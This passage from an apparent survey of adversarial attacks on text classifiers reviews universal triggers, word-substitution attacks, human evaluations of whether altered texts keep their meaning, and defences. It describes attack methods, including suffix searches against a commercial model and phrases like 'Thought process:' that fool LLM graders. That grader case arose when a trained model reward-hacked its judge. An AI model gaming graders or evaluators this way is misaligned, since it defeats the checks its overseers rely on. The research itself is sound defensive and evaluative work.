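| By hand | "bad bad bad" | 37.8 | "positive positive" | 47.2 |
| Random words, selected by loss | "pointless sooooo lifeless" | 11.3 | "captivates unforgettable sensual" | 20.3 |
| Gradient search | "sucks lifeless lifeless" | 8.6 | "vividly thought-provoking captivating" | 9.3 |
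| Gradient search with both filters | "irredeemably disgusting garbage" | about 4 | "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" | 12.1 |

Unlike Wallace and colleagues, Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words from their triggers. One of their examples puts "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a review that begins "As surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". A person might well call the result negative, or at least mixed. They report no human labels, so it is unclear how many of the flipped predictions were errors.

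The table also shows that the method accounts for little of the effect. Sampling random words and keeping the phrase with the best loss already reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 11.3%. Using gradients lowered it by about three more points, and adding the filters lowered it by another four or five. On negative reviews, the filtered search did worse than the plain one, although the paper claims better results than that baseline. Wallace and colleagues only reduced accuracy to 29.1%, but they did so without sentiment words, which makes their result much better evidence of a fault in the model.

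Some of the positive reviews on which the trigger failed follow criticism with praise, as in "frustrating and still oddly likable". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier gives more weight to the words after "but" or "still". If so, it handles those sentences much as a person would.

### Triggers on BERT and RoBERTa

Song and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on SST. Triggers built on the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy on negative reviews by 51.2 points, from 91.2%, but on positive reviews by only 13.9 points, from 92.9%. They ran the search on BERT too, but report only those triggers' effect on the LSTM, whose accuracy fell by 41.3 points on positive reviews and 25.3 on negative ones.

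A more direct test is the fact-checking experiment mentioned in the previous section. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, to predict whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They then searched for single words to put in front of the claim.

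The model's F1 on supported claims was 0.938. Adding the trigger "only" cut it to 0.014, "nothing" to 0.017, and "nobody" to 0.036. With these words added, "supports" is often no longer the correct label, since evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination doesn't show that only Cyprus is one.

Atanasova and colleagues searched for triggers that change a classifier's prediction from "supports" to "refutes". When they also used a second model to reward similarity to the original claim, the classifier's average F1 under the ten best triggers rose from 0.060 to 0.702, weakening the attack. The best trigger, "never", still left F1 at only 0.048. It plainly reverses a claim's meaning, but the similarity model did not exclude it. The next two, "every" and "didn", left F1 at 0.637 and 0.719.

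Triggers were much less effective in the other direction. On refuted claims, the ten best words for producing "supports" lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.749. The SNLI models were similarly hard to push towards "entailment", which is nearly the same judgement as "supports".

To get readable sentences, Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write new claims around the trigger words. With the trigger "already", it wrote "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize", which the fact-checker got wrong. Annotators gave the claims an average quality of 4.48 out of 5 and relabelled them, because GPT-2 had often missed the intended label. On the 156 claims built with the meaning-preserving triggers, the fact-checker's F1 was 0.635, compared with 0.866 on the original dataset. These are real errors if the labels are right, but annotators' agreement on the labels was low (0.38, where 1 is perfect),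 and a third annotator settled the disputes. The study also didn't test claims that GPT-2 wrote without trigger words, so some of the drop may come from the claims being unfamiliar and machine-written.

### Classifiers that fill in a blank

In prompt-based classification, a pre-trained model classifies text without a new output layer. The user puts a template such as "It was ___" before a review, and the label depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "good" or "bad" in the blank. This method works well after fine-tuning on only a few examples.

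Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, looked for triggers that would work on any classifier of this type, whatever its task. They hid words in Wikipedia passages and searched for the trigger t that most impaired RoBERTa-large's guesses:

minimise (1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x, t)

where x is a passage from the set D with one word hidden and y is the hidden word. The search needs only the public pre-trained model and 512 passages per trigger. It uses no labels and no access to the classifier that the attacker will eventually face.

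The tests covered six tasks, which were detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech, classifying film reviews in two datasets, and sorting news by topic. The strongest set of five-token triggers flipped 49.9% of correct predictions on average, compared with about 18% for sets of random words. An attack counted as successful if any of three triggers worked, which raises both numbers. Results varied widely with the template. On AG News the average was 43.9%, plus or minus 38.3 points. Templates containing ordinary words were more resistant than those that only put a blank next to the text.

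The triggers include "Email Cancel Send" and "Videos Loading Replay". They look like leftovers from web pages, and Xu and colleagues think RoBERTa picked up accidental patterns from badly cleaned training text. "Email Cancel Send" is unrelated to any film or to the truth of a news story, so these flips are much better evidence of model error than the fact-checking ones.

The same triggers, reused without a new search, flipped about 41% of correct predictions when BERT-large replaced RoBERTa. The attack's success rate fell as the classifiers got more training examples. On conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, an adapted version of the attack flipped about 9% of correct predictions, barely more than the 7% for random words. Fine-tuning had changed the summary token's final vector so much that a trigger found beforehand had little effect.

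That result only covers triggers found on the model before fine-tuning. An attacker with the fine-tuned model could search on it directly, as Atanasova and colleagues did. There is little published evidence on how well such a search works against ordinary BERT-style classifiers when the triggers clearly leave the correct label unchanged. Song and colleagues' transfer result for negative reviews is about the best available.

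### Decision models and graders

Recent work has moved to models that handle many tasks. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that takes a developer's question, such as whether a news item is about sport, and returns probabilities for the possible answers instead of writing text. The vendor does not release the weights, so attackers cannot run a gradient search, and it is unclear how closely Jev resembles BERT.

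The attack uses an evolutionary search instead. It keeps the 16 best suffixes so far and makes 64 new ones in each round by inserting, deleting, swapping or copying words. The words come from a list of about 110, from which the researchers removed any that name the subject of the question. A suffix's score is the average probability that Jev assigns to the wrong answer, "no", over ten documents. The search limits each suffix to 32 tokens and tries at most 5,000 candidates.

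Across nine datasets, the resulting suffixes flipped the answer for 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. Plain orders to answer "no" failed in all 10,240 tests. The successful suffixes are odd half-questions, such as "is 'no' accurate for category of question below". They have nothing to do with whether a text is about sport, so the correct answer should stay the same. The suffixes depend on their exact wording, since no shortened or rearranged version flipped the answer for more than 4% of the documents.

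Liu and colleagues then tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, which involve different tasks. The average success rate over the 72 pairs was 18%, but results varied widely. A suffix found on full-length scientific papers flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets, including AG News. The suffix found on AG News itself had flipped only 10% of unseen news items. The search stops once a suffix passes a modest threshold on its ten documents, so a low rate may reflect a weak suffix rather than a robust model.

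Universal phrases also work against models that grade other models' answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this by accident while training a model with a grader's verdicts as its reward (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The model collapsed into writing little more than phrases like "Thought process:", which the grader kept accepting. Because the phrase is the entire answer, the correct label is clear, since "Thought process:" cannot be a right answer to anything the grader was checking.

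The graders saw the question, a reference answer and the empty response. On a benchmark covering many subjects, these are the shares of empty responses they accepted:

| Grader | "Thought process:" (%) | Average over ten phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

All five date from 2025 or earlier. The differences are large enough that a result for one grader is a poor guide to another. The differences also depend on the questions. On a second benchmark, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

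Other researchers have optimised fixed phrases to weaken a chat model's refusals, and they disagree about how well such phrases carry over between models.

### Filtering, trapping and retraining

The simplest defence relies on the oddness of most triggers. Xu and colleagues deleted every word whose removal made the text more probable under GPT-2. This cut the success rate of their strongest triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. The filter also deletes unusual words that belong in the text, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points on SST and 5.0 on hate speech. They did not try it on fluent triggers, which would contain fewer words for it to delete. Song and colleagues' eight-word SNLI triggers, for example, had a lower GPT-2 loss than the original hypotheses.

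DARCY, the defence by Le and colleagues, sets a trap for the attacker's gradient search. For each label, the defender picks a few "trapdoor" words, adds them to training texts from other classes, and trains the classifier to give those texts the trapdoor's label. If the trapdoor for "positive" is "queen gambit", the classifier learns to label negative reviews containing those words as positive. The search will probably find that shortcut, or something close to it, first. A second network uses the classifier's last layer to flag texts that set off a trapdoor.

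DARCY separated attacked texts from clean ones almost perfectly in most tests when the attacker was unaware of the trap. A more careful attacker can skip the 20 most promising candidates at each step. The table shows how well detectors did against that attacker when BERT was the classifier. In "self-attack", a simpler defence, the defender runs the trigger search on their own model and trains a detector on the results.

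| Detector | MR: caught / false alarms (%) | SST: caught / false alarms (%) | AG News: caught / false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (USE) | 64.1 / 55.1 | 63.7 / 57.7 | 70.8 / 50.3 |
| Self-attack | 95.2 / 4.1 | 82.5 / 1.7 | 84.0 / 0.1 |
| DARCY, one trapdoor per label | 50.7 / 3.9 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 40.7 / 0.1 |
| DARCY, five trapdoors per label | 85.3 / 4.0 | 89.4 / 1.6 | 94.0 / 0.1 |

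DARCY is nearly useless here with one trapdoor but works well with five. Self-attack also works well and beats DARCY on MR. The sentence similarity check does little better than chance.

An attacker who also has the detector can search for triggers that avoid it, and detection then falls sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors. Le and colleagues found that trapdoors remained partly effective, except on SST, when an attacker copied the defended model through queries and searched for triggers on the copy. But an attacker could instead take a trigger from an unrelated model, or from word counts in a public dataset, and nothing would steer that choice toward a trapdoor.

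Retraining is the most direct remedy. Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between searching for triggers and training on reviews with those triggers in front, for 100 rounds. They report in their abstract that accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but their results table gives a rise from 3% to 49% for triggers meant to turn negative reviews positive. Accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. Mixing the original reviews back into the training data gave a worse result, 33% under attack. Even the best version mislabels about half of the attacked reviews, and accuracy fluctuated a good deal from round to round. They conclude that the original weakness came from the dataset and not the model, but this experiment can't show that, because a different model trained on the same reviews might have been less vulnerable.

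Zhao and colleagues had more success with graders, where bad inputs are easier to define. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the ten test phrases was among the additions. The smaller of the two retrained graders accepted almost no empty answers and still agreed closely with human graders on real ones. Much of this resistance came from training on ordinary grading examples, since an earlier grader trained without the added sentences accepted only 0.1% of empty answers on the many-subject benchmark. On the second benchmark, that earlier grader accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% and 2.8% for the retrained graders. The larger retrained grader still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on that benchmark.

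## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning: four re-examinations

A universal trigger leaves the original text in place, so a reader can usually still tell what the right label is. A word substitution removes some of the words the label depends on, and only the attack's own filters check the replacements. Four studies published between 2020 and 2022 tested whether the replacements are close enough to the original words. Three concluded that most altered texts break the rules the attacks are supposed to follow. The fourth had people make the substitutions by hand, and it also provided some of the best evidence against the most sceptical conclusion.

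### "Similar" is an easier question than "same meaning"

TextFooler's developers asked their judges whether the altered texts were similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording overstates how well an attack preserves meaning, because passages that share most of their words look similar even if the swaps change the meaning. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, offers a ready-made form for such similarity ratings, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

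Morris and colleagues instead showed people the two passages side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Because the rest of the sentence, which names the people who made the film, is unchanged, someone might well call the whole sentences similar, but they would not say that the highlighted words mean the same thing.

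The researchers set the threshold at an average of 4, or "agree". They took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers on each. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, which is close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. On a typical text, only about five of the ten people chose the same answer.

The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because TextFooler attacked BERT and the genetic attack targeted an LSTM. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because it checks sentence similarity. The number of changes probably matters too, since the genetic attack replaced more than twice as many words in the inventors' own tests on IMDB.

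The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some are errors that people almost never make. Across 3,115 altered texts, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

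In a separate test, people saw a mix of original and altered MR sentences and judged which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of TextFooler's sentences, missing the other 43%, and mistook 18.6% of the originals for altered ones.

### TextFooler with stricter filters

To see how well the attack would work under stricter rules, Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted. It uses TextFooler's search but raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and it rejects any swap that LanguageTool marks as an error. They based both thresholds on human ratings. For words, they asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For sentences, they generated texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and found that people on average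 agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. The 0.98 is measured with a BERT-based sentence encoder rather than USE, so it can't be compared directly with TextFooler's 0.878.

The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. People rated only the three sets of reviews.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler (%) | Success, TFAdjusted (%) |
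|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The ratings rose to about 4, although Yelp's was still just below that, and people's accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences dropped to 58.8%. Attack success rates fell by at least 71 points on every dataset. Some of the remaining successes are obvious model errors. For example, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

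Morris and colleagues then removed the constraints one at a time. Without the word-similarity limit, the attack's success rate rose back to between 52.9% (MR) and 87.1% (IMDB). Without the sentence-similarity limit, it reached only 22.9% to 45.0%, and without the grammar check it rose by less than two points. The word-similarity limit therefore accounts for most of the drop in success. Without it, even a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 lets through enough poor replacements to fool BERT on more than half of the texts.

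Loose filters can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler's inventors reported higher success rates than the genetic attack had achieved, but according to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler accepted word similarities down to 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. They ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews, with identical constraints each time:

| Constraints | Search | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
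|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, but it used 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Its success rate was at most four points higher, whereas the choice of constraints changed the rate by about 80 points. TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser constraints, and the real advantage of its search is that it needs far fewer queries.

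### Rating one replacement at a time

People who rate a whole passage may overlook individual swaps. Hauser and colleagues therefore had crowd workers rate single replacements from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within an 11-word fragment, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning survives) to 7 (strongly agree).

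In a trial run, many workers misread even this question and agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a note explaining the difference between fitting the same sentence and having the same meaning, and screened workers with pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context (%) |
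|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". The researchers called a replacement valid if its average rating passed that mark, and an altered text valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and p(valid) is the share of single replacements that are valid, the share of valid texts is roughly

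Σ p(i) × p(valid)^i

For TextFooler, p(valid) is 0.24, so a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 0.24² = 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. The overall share of valid texts depends almost entirely on how many have only one or two changes. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, 26% of the altered Yelp texts and 11% of the altered AG News texts had one or two changes. If half of those Yelp texts had one change and half had two, they would contribute 0.13 × 24% + 0.13 × 5.8% = 3.9% to the total, and all the longer attacks would add at most one more point.

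The published estimates of the share of successful attacks that preserve meaning are about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's best-known claim, that 96–99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, comes from these estimates.

Hauser and colleagues also measured how much the attacks depend on poor replacements. The word-similarity limit of 0.5 removed most of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News and reduced those of PWWS about as much. The success rate of PWWS fell from 64.95% to 16.38% on AG News and from 92.23% to 33.26% on Yelp.

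TextFooler already had that limit. When the researchers kept its thresholds but compared each altered sentence with the original text instead of the previous version, the attack's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Removing the sentence check had raised the rates only to 88.79% and 91.40%, so the published check blocked few attacks. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rates dropped to 7.51% and 11.09%, in the same range as TFAdjusted's.

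They don't regard TFAdjusted's limits as the right ones, though. Workers accepted some replacements with similarities well below 0.9, which such a strict limit excludes. TFAdjusted's success rate therefore probably underestimates how often a meaning-preserving attack is possible.

### Why so few replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad replacements to the lists of candidate words that the attacks choose from.

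WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools these lists to get its candidates. In "I highly recommend it", the intended sense of "recommend" has the synonym "commend". The word can also mean to push for something, and that sense adds "urge" and "advocate", which do not fit. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements PWWS had made in AG News items to fool BERT. Only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in a different one. This probably explains why PWWS nearly matched TextFooler when Hauser's workers saw the words alone but fell well behind when the workers saw them in context.

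For the other attacks, Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and collected 30 candidates for each word from three sources. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30. BAE uses the masked version and BERT-Attack uses the visible one, although Chiang and Lee list them the other way round.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
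|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best source offers a right-sense synonym for only about one word in five. The last column probably includes some acceptable words, since nobody rated them and WordNet doesn't list all words with close meanings as synonyms. An automatic tool decided which sense each word had and will have made some mistakes. Hauser's workers accepted 24% of TextFooler's final replacements, far more than the table would suggest if only right-sense synonyms were acceptable. The WordNet counts are better evidence of how much the attacks depend on their filters than of how many altered texts are valid.

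Chiang and Lee tested each of the usual filters and found that none of them reliably removes the bad candidates.

**Word similarity.** On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a similarity threshold on counter-fitted embeddings scored 0.980 at separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms and at least 0.900 at separating them from random words, but only 0.627 at separating them from synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than guessing, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" in the embeddings than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word ending over true synonyms.

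**Sentence similarity.** Between one and ten words in AG News items were replaced, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) similarity score was computed over the usual 15-word window. The average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even when the replacements were random common words. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. The encoder seems to respond mainly to how many words the two texts share.

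**Grammar.** They took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

TFAdjusted appeared to add no grammatical errors, but Chiang and Lee found that many of its replacements give a verb the wrong ending. LanguageTool misses these errors, and a high similarity threshold makes them more likely. But a wrong verb ending rarely changes what a sentence means, so a classifier that changes its label because of one has still made a mistake.

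### Asking people to fool the classifier

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people choose better replacement words than the algorithms do. They used 43 crowd workers and a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB. The workers could only replace single words. After each change they saw the classifier's new confidence, and colours showed them which words mattered most to its prediction. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes for each review.

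Crowd workers fooled RoBERTa on 86% of the reviews when they could change words freely, but on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to keep the meaning and the grammar. Academic researchers in the field did even worse.

The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same reviews. One of them, SememePSO, picks words that share basic units of meaning and uses many queries to search for combinations of them. A new group of people rated how positive and how natural each text was. The sentiment figures below cover successful attacks, the query counts cover only the successful attacks that kept the original sentiment, and the grammar figures cover all attempts.

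| Attacker | Success (%) | Original sentiment kept (%) | Queries per text | More grammar errors than the original (% of texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 11 | 34.7 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 38.2 | 86 | 3,558 | 37.1 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 515 | 56.5 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 293 | 92.4 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 140,956 | 22.4 |

People needed far fewer queries than any of the algorithms, although the count leaves out the queries used to produce the colours. Their texts were not clearly better in quality, since most differences in naturalness between the human texts and the algorithms' were not statistically significant. People also preserved sentiment less well than any of the algorithms, despite being told to preserve it, perhaps because changing a review's opinion was the easiest way to change the prediction.

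Mozes and colleagues take the low human success rate as a sign of how hard the task is, and suggest that attacks may need to rewrite whole phrases. The result is weaker evidence of whether valid word substitutions exist, because people tried a few dozen versions at most and an algorithm can try thousands.

TextFooler's row matters more for the dispute over validity. The attack fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of the reviews, and raters still recognised the original sentiment in 93% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives real errors on about 92% of the reviews, compared with about 28% for the human attackers. These figures are slightly too high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, but they are still very hard to reconcile with the idea that 96% of TextFooler's successes are meaningless.

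One of the printed examples shows how a substitution can be invalid even though the review keeps its overall meaning. A reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. The altered text is invalid by the standard of Hauser and colleagues. But raters who saw the whole review gave it the most negative score possible, because the rest of it made the reviewer's opinion clear, and RoBERTa should have been able to classify it as negative for the same reason.

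### Testing the sceptical case

The 96–99% figure depends on several choices, including the assumption that the replacements in a text are independent of each other. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but think this makes their estimate generous to the attacks. People are probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one separately, and most of the attacks choose a relatively mild word for the final swap.

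The mild final swap could just as well make the estimate too low. In a text with only one change, that change is the final one, so it should be valid more often than the average of 24%, and such texts supply most of the 4%. Valid replacements may also cluster, because some sentences have more words with good synonyms than others. For example, if four texts have three changes each and the only three valid replacements of the 12 are all in one text, a quarter of the texts are valid, whereas the formula gives 0.25³ = 1.6%. The true share could be several times the published one, though under the same rule it would probably still be a minority.

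The rule is also strict. A review with 13 replacements fails if a single one is bad, even if that word has nothing to do with the verdict. In one example from Morris and colleagues, a film's "clever bits" became "clever smithereens". That would fail, although it wouldn't change how readers understood the reviewer's opinion of the film.

The estimate also doesn't show how often a valid attack *exists*, because TextFooler stops at the first version that works without searching for a better one. If 4% of its successes on Yelp are valid, it produced valid attacks for between 3% and 4% of all the reviews it attacked. TFAdjusted, which considers only close matches, fooled BERT on 5.3% of Yelp reviews and 13.9% of IMDB reviews.

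The most serious problem is that all these ratings concern meaning, whereas the classifier's task is to give the right label. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks on MR, nine of which TextFooler completed. Two of them clearly turn praise into criticism. "Beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and a story "powerful enough" to fill the screen with intrigue became "pompous enough". Most of the others, including the "smithereens" example, are clumsy but leave the verdict fairly clear. In one case the dataset's label looks wrong. The original says that missteps send a fascinating story "down the path of the mundane" but is labeled positive, so BERT's switch to negative was arguably an improvement.

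### Labels that survive when meaning doesn't

The largest study of this question is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They recruited 378 people to judge texts from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first labelled single texts as positive or negative and said whether a computer had altered them. Later they saw originals and altered versions together and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). These are the results for the attacks covered in earlier sections:

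| Texts | Correct label from people (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8 | – | 21.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 61.5 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 63.9 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.7 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.7 | 55.9 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 2.11 | 60.3 |

People gave TextFooler's texts a mediocre score for preserving meaning but labelled them correctly almost as often as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. This fits the 92% label agreement that TextFooler's inventors found with only two judges. On sentiment, then, the sceptics are right that TextFooler changes what texts say, but most of the model errors it causes are real, because the correct label usually stays the same.

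The attacks that use a language model did much worse. With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. For nearly half of BAE's and CLARE's texts, people chose the same label as the fooled classifier, so it makes little sense to count all of these as the classifier's mistakes. BERT-Attack did somewhat better, but fell short of the 85% that its inventors reported on IMDB.

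CLARE's score also conflicts with its inventors' study, in which judges found its texts closer in meaning to the originals than TextFooler's. That study used news items, where a fluent but inaccurate noun usually doesn't change the topic. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews, where a fluent adjective can reverse the verdict. They also picked texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, which over-represents heavily altered texts. This may have lowered the scores for meaning, which fell as the number of changes rose, but they found no such link for labels.

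They also conclude that an attack that fools a classifier may be of little use to an attacker, because spam, hate speech and fake news have to work on human readers after getting past a filter, and people suspected 60% of the altered texts. That matters for security, but a classifier still makes an error when it mislabels an odd-looking review.

People can often identify the right label from the words that remain after an attack, though the models often can't. TextFooler seems to succeed by removing words that the model associates with the right label and inserting words that it has rarely seen or associates with a different one. In the AG News attacks by Hauser and colleagues, the typical removed word appeared 736 times in the training data, and the typical inserted word appeared 18 times. About 67% of the removed words were most common in texts with the correct label, compared with 25%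 of the inserted ones.

### Tasks where a change of meaning is a change of label

Word substitutions are less likely to change the correct label in sentiment classification than in most tasks, because reviewers tend to express their verdict in several places. In other tasks, the correct label can depend on a single word, as in the earlier NLI examples.

Models that grade the quality of written responses are an extreme case. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) reports that human annotators judged 65% of good responses to be bad after TextFooler altered them. Clumsy wording barely affects the sentiment of a review, but it does lower the quality of a response, so a grader that gives the altered response a lower score is usually right.

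Results for financial news fall in between. In a small check for *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), the original label still fitted 59% of the texts from a new paraphrasing attack and 50% of those from the strongest rival attack. According to the paper, such rates vary widely between studies, depending on the instructions, the raters and the dataset. So comparisons within one study, like those in the table above, are safer than comparisons between studies.

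The harshest ratings come from misinformation detection. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams attacked several credibility classifiers. Three annotators checked a sample of the entries by hand. According to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, they found that 318 texts kept their meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. These totals make word substitution look better than it was, because some teams only swapped letters for lookalike characters, which barely changes the meaning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) says that, in the manual evaluation, replacing words often changed the meaning of the whole phrase and made the text unusable.

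*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) presents an attack that replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions and also deletes some words. Only 7% of the rated texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changed meanings to the language model, which sometimes proposed antonyms, and suggests that the deletions may have caused much of the nonsense. All of the rated texts came from the fact-checking task, and 96% were from attacks on a RoBERTa model trained to resist them, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

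The annotators rated meaning, not the correct label, so some of the 63% may still be model errors. Such errors are probably rarer than in sentiment analysis, because changing a name, number or verb often changes the claim, and the evidence may no longer support it.

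## Defences against word substitution: retraining, randomisation and proofs

In adversarial training, the defender runs an attack on the training data, gives each altered text the label of its original, and trains the classifier on the original and altered texts together. The results conflict. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness on the same dataset. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, report a larger gain, from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR and from 12.4% to 34.2% on IMDB.

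Hauser and colleagues tested retraining by running TextFooler on the full AG News and Yelp training sets, which produced 103,026 altered news items and 179,335 altered reviews. Training on these cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 84.99% to 56.20%, but raised it on Yelp from 90.47% to 95.12%. They suspect that Yelp reviews are too easy to attack. TextFooler changed only 16% of the words in Yelp reviews on average, compared with 24% in news items, so the model may have learned less from the altered reviews.

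A more general weakness of retraining, according to Bao and colleagues, is that the set of altered texts is fixed, while the attacker starts a new search against the retrained model. Each altered text also covers only one of possibly many ways to fool the model.

The defender could instead attack the model afresh throughout training, but most attacks are too slow for that. Even a single pass of TextFooler over AG News, with retraining, took 45 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, therefore built an attack that alters many texts in parallel. In each round, it does the following:

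1. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which the text's summary vector would have to move for the loss to rise fastest.
2. It picks the word whose embedding has the largest gradient.
3. It asks BERT for replacements and drops those with a word similarity below 0.5.
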